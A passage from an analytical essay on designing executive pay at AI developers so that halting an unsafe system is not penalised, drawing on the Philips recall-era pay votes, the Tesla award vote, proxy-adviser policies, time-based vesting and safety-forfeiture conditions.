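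Shareholders approved that year's pay report with at least 94% of the vote, but 76% voted against discharging the management board. Philips said those opposed were following advice from proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, which wanted to signal discontent with one former board member. He was almost certainly van Houten, the only member to leave that year.

Together, the votes suggest that the adjustment was the main reason for the defeat in 2022 and that the recall made shareholders less forgiving. They don't fully separate the two effects, because shareholders may have considered a vote against discharge too severe until more of the damage was clear. Dutch investors were also unusually critical of pay that spring, with protests at several other companies. The two leading proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, opposed 31%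 and 33% of Dutch pay proposals that season, according to the *Dutch Proxy Season Review 2022* (2022).

After the defeat, Philips stopped automatically giving top executives the same adjustments as other staff. Before the vote, it had already decided to tie bonuses from 2022 onward to an adjusted profit figure that it already published, with defined exclusions. According to the 2023 edition of Philips' *Report of the Remuneration Committee*, the board lowered the payout for sales growth from 200% to 175% because orders had fallen, and the payout for profit from 180% to 175% to remove a benefit from how it had treated the cost of a US legal settlement over the recall. These reductions took nine percentage points off the bonuses, but the financial goals alone still paid 145% of the whole target bonus.

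An AI company's board would be asking for more than Philips did. Philips' shareholders refused to excuse a parts shortage, even though the voluntary recall counted in full. An exemption for safety halts would excuse something much closer to the recall itself. The AI company's board would have one advantage over Philips because it could ask before shareholders had lost anything.

### Pandemic bonuses and the Tesla vote

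Tesla's shareholders approved Elon Musk's 2025 award, including its clause for outside events, with over 75% of the vote, although ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against it. Three differences might explain why Tesla's board won and Philips' board lost: Tesla's clause covered events outside the company's control, its board wrote the terms in advance, and Musk controlled many votes.

Philips' component shortage was about as external as the events Tesla's clause covers, so an outside cause doesn't explain the difference. ISS's pandemic guidance also suggests that investors do not excuse every outside shock. Early on, in its *US Preliminary Compensation Policies FAQ regarding COVID*, ISS expected many companies to adjust their bonus plans. But in *US Compensation Policies and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), it generally disapproved of midyear changes and wanted companies to explain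 how the pandemic had made the original goals impossible or the plan obsolete, and why the changes did not reflect management's performance.

Musk's own stake in Tesla may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If an executive casts 20% of all votes for his own award and total support is 75%, then 69% of the other votes were also in favor. Voting control would explain much more at SpaceX, where Musk held most of the votes before the listing.

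Whether the exception was written in advance could explain both votes. Tesla's shareholders approved the clause before anyone knew whether Musk would need it, while Philips' shareholders learned about the allowance when the payments were already due. But what shareholders had recently lost or stood to gain could explain the votes just as well. Philips' shareholders had lost half their money, while Tesla's were voting on an award that pays in full only if the company reaches a value of $8.5 trillion.

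Tesla's shareholders also had to accept or reject the award as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many supported the exemption or were comfortable letting directors interpret its unclear wording. They might vote very differently after the board had used the clause.

The Philips case shows that an outside cause does not guarantee shareholders' support. Neither case shows that writing an exemption in advance would guarantee it. Better evidence would come from a vote held after a board applied an exemption it had written in advance, preferably at a company whose share price had fallen.

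### How proxy advisers judge adjustments

ISS does not automatically reject metric adjustments. Its *US Executive Compensation Policies FAQ* describes a two-stage review for 2026. A statistical screen first compares the chief executive's pay with shareholder returns and financial results at the company and its peers. If the screen shows a serious mismatch, analysts examine the pay plan in detail. A halt that lowers the share price could therefore lead to closer review even if the company has no exemption.

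Two of the screen's measures now cover five years instead of three, which should reduce the effect of one bad year. In the detailed review, analysts consider how much discretion the committee has and what limits it, how clearly the company explains its adjustments, and whether outside factors affected results. They can also compare the pay an executive was granted with the value she received or could still receive, and ask what caused the difference.

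ISS generally gives no credit for information missing from the proxy statement, so a board could not rely on an exemption disclosed only in a separately filed award agreement. The board would need to explain the terms in the proxy statement when it granted the award, and again after any halt.

Skadden's *ISS Issues Updated FAQs on US Executive Compensation Policies for 2025* (2025) lists poorly explained metric adjustments and excessive complexity among ISS's concerns about performance awards. Several concerns together are likely to lead to a negative recommendation. This makes an exemption harder to design, because each certifier, cap and deferred payment that protects investors also makes the award harder to understand. A board may have to leave out some useful safeguards to keep the terms readable.

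Glass Lewis scores pay plans from 0 to 100 and considers upward discretion and one-time awards, according to JD Supra's *ISS and Glass Lewis Release Compensation-Related Updates For 2026 Proxy Season*. A committee that followed a formula written in advance could argue that it had used no discretion. Glass Lewis might disagree if the formula depended on the committee's estimate of lost sales.

From September 2027, Glass Lewis plans to let investors choose among four sets of recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026). One is flexible about governance at companies with strong shareholder returns. Another gives weight to risks across an investor's whole portfolio. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would bear some of the damage that an unsafe AI system did to its other holdings, so it might support an exemption that an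 investor in the AI developer alone would oppose. Glass Lewis could therefore recommend both for and against the same exemption.

If fewer than 70% of votes favor the pay plan, ISS reviews how the board's pay committee responded, and it expects the strongest response when support is below 50%. It may recommend voting against committee members who do too little.

The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies from shareholder votes on executive pay could cover recently listed AI developers, but investors might still oppose their directors over pay. Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* reports that, where a company has pay concerns but no pay vote, half of investor respondents supported opposing the chair of the compensation committee in the first year, and a further 41% supported opposing all its members. ISS received 141 responses from investors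 and related organizations, so the survey does not cover shareholders as a whole.

The advisers' influence is uncertain. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes a federal antitrust investigation, new state laws and a presidential order directed at the industry, although the firms have won some important court cases. The Tesla vote shows that a board can win without the advisers' support, but a board with less enthusiastic shareholders cannot count on the same result.

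### Shares that vest slowly

Long time-based vesting avoids most disputes about adjustments because there is no measured result to adjust. *ISS Announces Benchmark Policy Updates for the 2026 Proxy Season* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes ISS's adoption of a more favorable policy toward time-based awards. ISS now views them positively if they have long vesting or holding periods, according to WTW's *ISS announces its most consequential US compensation updates* (2025).

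Compensation Advisory Partners' *ISS and Glass Lewis 2026 Policy Updates* (2025) reports that institutional investors had raised concerns about performance awards and supported a mix of mostly time-based shares, provided executives had to wait longer for them. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, also supports long time-based vesting. ISS has not asked boards to abandon performance awards and still gives companies credit for well-designed ones.

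In the $4 billion example, an executive with 100,000 time-based shares would receive all of them, worth $9.5 million, after the halt. A performance award with a perfect add-back would pay her the same amount, but time-based shares don't require anyone to certify the halt or estimate the lost sales, and they give her no reason to exaggerate either one.

Long vesting can also make executives more concerned about delayed accidents. Suppose continuing to operate a system creates a 3% chance each year of an accident that makes the company's shares worthless, while halting it lowers the share price permanently by 10%. An executive who can sell after three years faces an 8.7% chance of her shares becoming worthless if she continues, so halting costs her more on average. If she must wait five years, the chance rises to 14.1%, and continuing costs her more on average.

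The longer wait also gives the share price time to recover. If the 10% fall has shrunk to 2% by the time she can sell, halting costs her only 2% of her award's value. An add-back cannot do this, because it changes the number of shares she receives, not their price.

Anthropic's reported awards already lack financial goals, so its executives face no penalty for missing one. But their 2025 units vest quarterly, which doesn't create the same long exposure. This matters less for the founders because of their existing holdings.

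The main disadvantage of time-based shares is that they also pay executives when the company fails for ordinary reasons. If Larkfield's revenue fell to $100 billion because customers disliked its products, its performance award would pay nothing, while a time-based award would still deliver every share, though probably at a lower price. Because time-based shares are more certain to pay out, a board can grant fewer of them. An executive who received 80,000 time-based shares instead of 100,000 performance shares would have $8 million instead of $10 million without the halt, and $7.6 million instead of $5.7 million after it.

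Long vesting also gives the board more time to dismiss an executive before she receives her shares. If she expects to lose five years of awards for ordering an unpopular halt, not having a revenue goal won't help her much. The terms should let her keep the shares if the board dismisses her for a good-faith halt, but she should still receive them on the original dates, so that an accident caused by decisions she made before leaving could still reduce their value.

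### Other goals and safety conditions

A board that wants to keep performance goals could choose ones that do not depend on revenue or market value, such as system reliability or research progress. It could also add a safety condition that cancels executives' shares if they ignore a serious danger.

| Alternative | Shares lost because of a missed goal | Fall in the value of existing holdings |
|---|---|---|
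| Long time-based vesting | Removed, if the executive keeps her job | Remains |
| Goals without revenue or market value | Removed, if the goals do not depend on a release | Remains |
| Safety condition added to a revenue goal | Remains | Remains |

Some nonfinancial goals, such as releasing a new model by June or reaching a certain number of users, would penalize a halt just as a revenue goal does. A goal for the quality of the company's safety research would not, but directors would have to judge that quality, and investors might doubt the directors' independence.

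Philips' pay reports give investors some reason for doubt. Individual goals, which included quality and staff engagement, accounted for 20% of van Houten's target bonus. In 2021, the year of the recall, the board rated him so highly on these goals that he received 30% of the target bonus for them, rather than 20%. In 2022, the executives who gave up their bonuses had earned them on individual goals, even though the company missed the minimum for all three financial measures. In the long-term award that ended in 2023, sustainability goals also paid well above target, while shareholder return and earnings per share paid nothing.

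If executives keep being paid for nonfinancial goals when the company does badly, shareholders may reasonably see that pay as extra salary, even if the directors judged each goal fairly. Shareholders who spoke to Philips after the 2022 vote asked for a better explanation of the individual ratings.

A safety condition gives executives a reason to halt by making it costlier to continue. Suppose a halt would reduce an executive's performance award from 100,000 shares to 60,000. Under the condition, she loses the whole award if an outside evaluator discovers that she kept a system running after it crossed a published danger threshold. If q is the chance of discovery, and the share price stays the same, she receives more shares on average by halting when:

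60,000 > (1 − q) × 100,000

She therefore halts only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. With a time-based award, she loses no shares by halting, so any real chance of discovery is enough to make her halt. A safety condition works much better with slow-vesting shares than with a revenue goal that penalizes halting.

The condition should apply to ignoring or concealing a danger, not to the number of incidents. Transocean's bonuses showed that a falling incident rate can hide a catastrophe, and cancelling shares after any accident would encourage executives to keep accidents secret. Even a well-written condition could encourage secrecy in an executive who had already broken it, since reporting the danger would prove the breach. The board could let her keep most of the award if she promptly stopped and reported the danger, for the same reason that a penalty for fault should be lower after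 a prompt halt.
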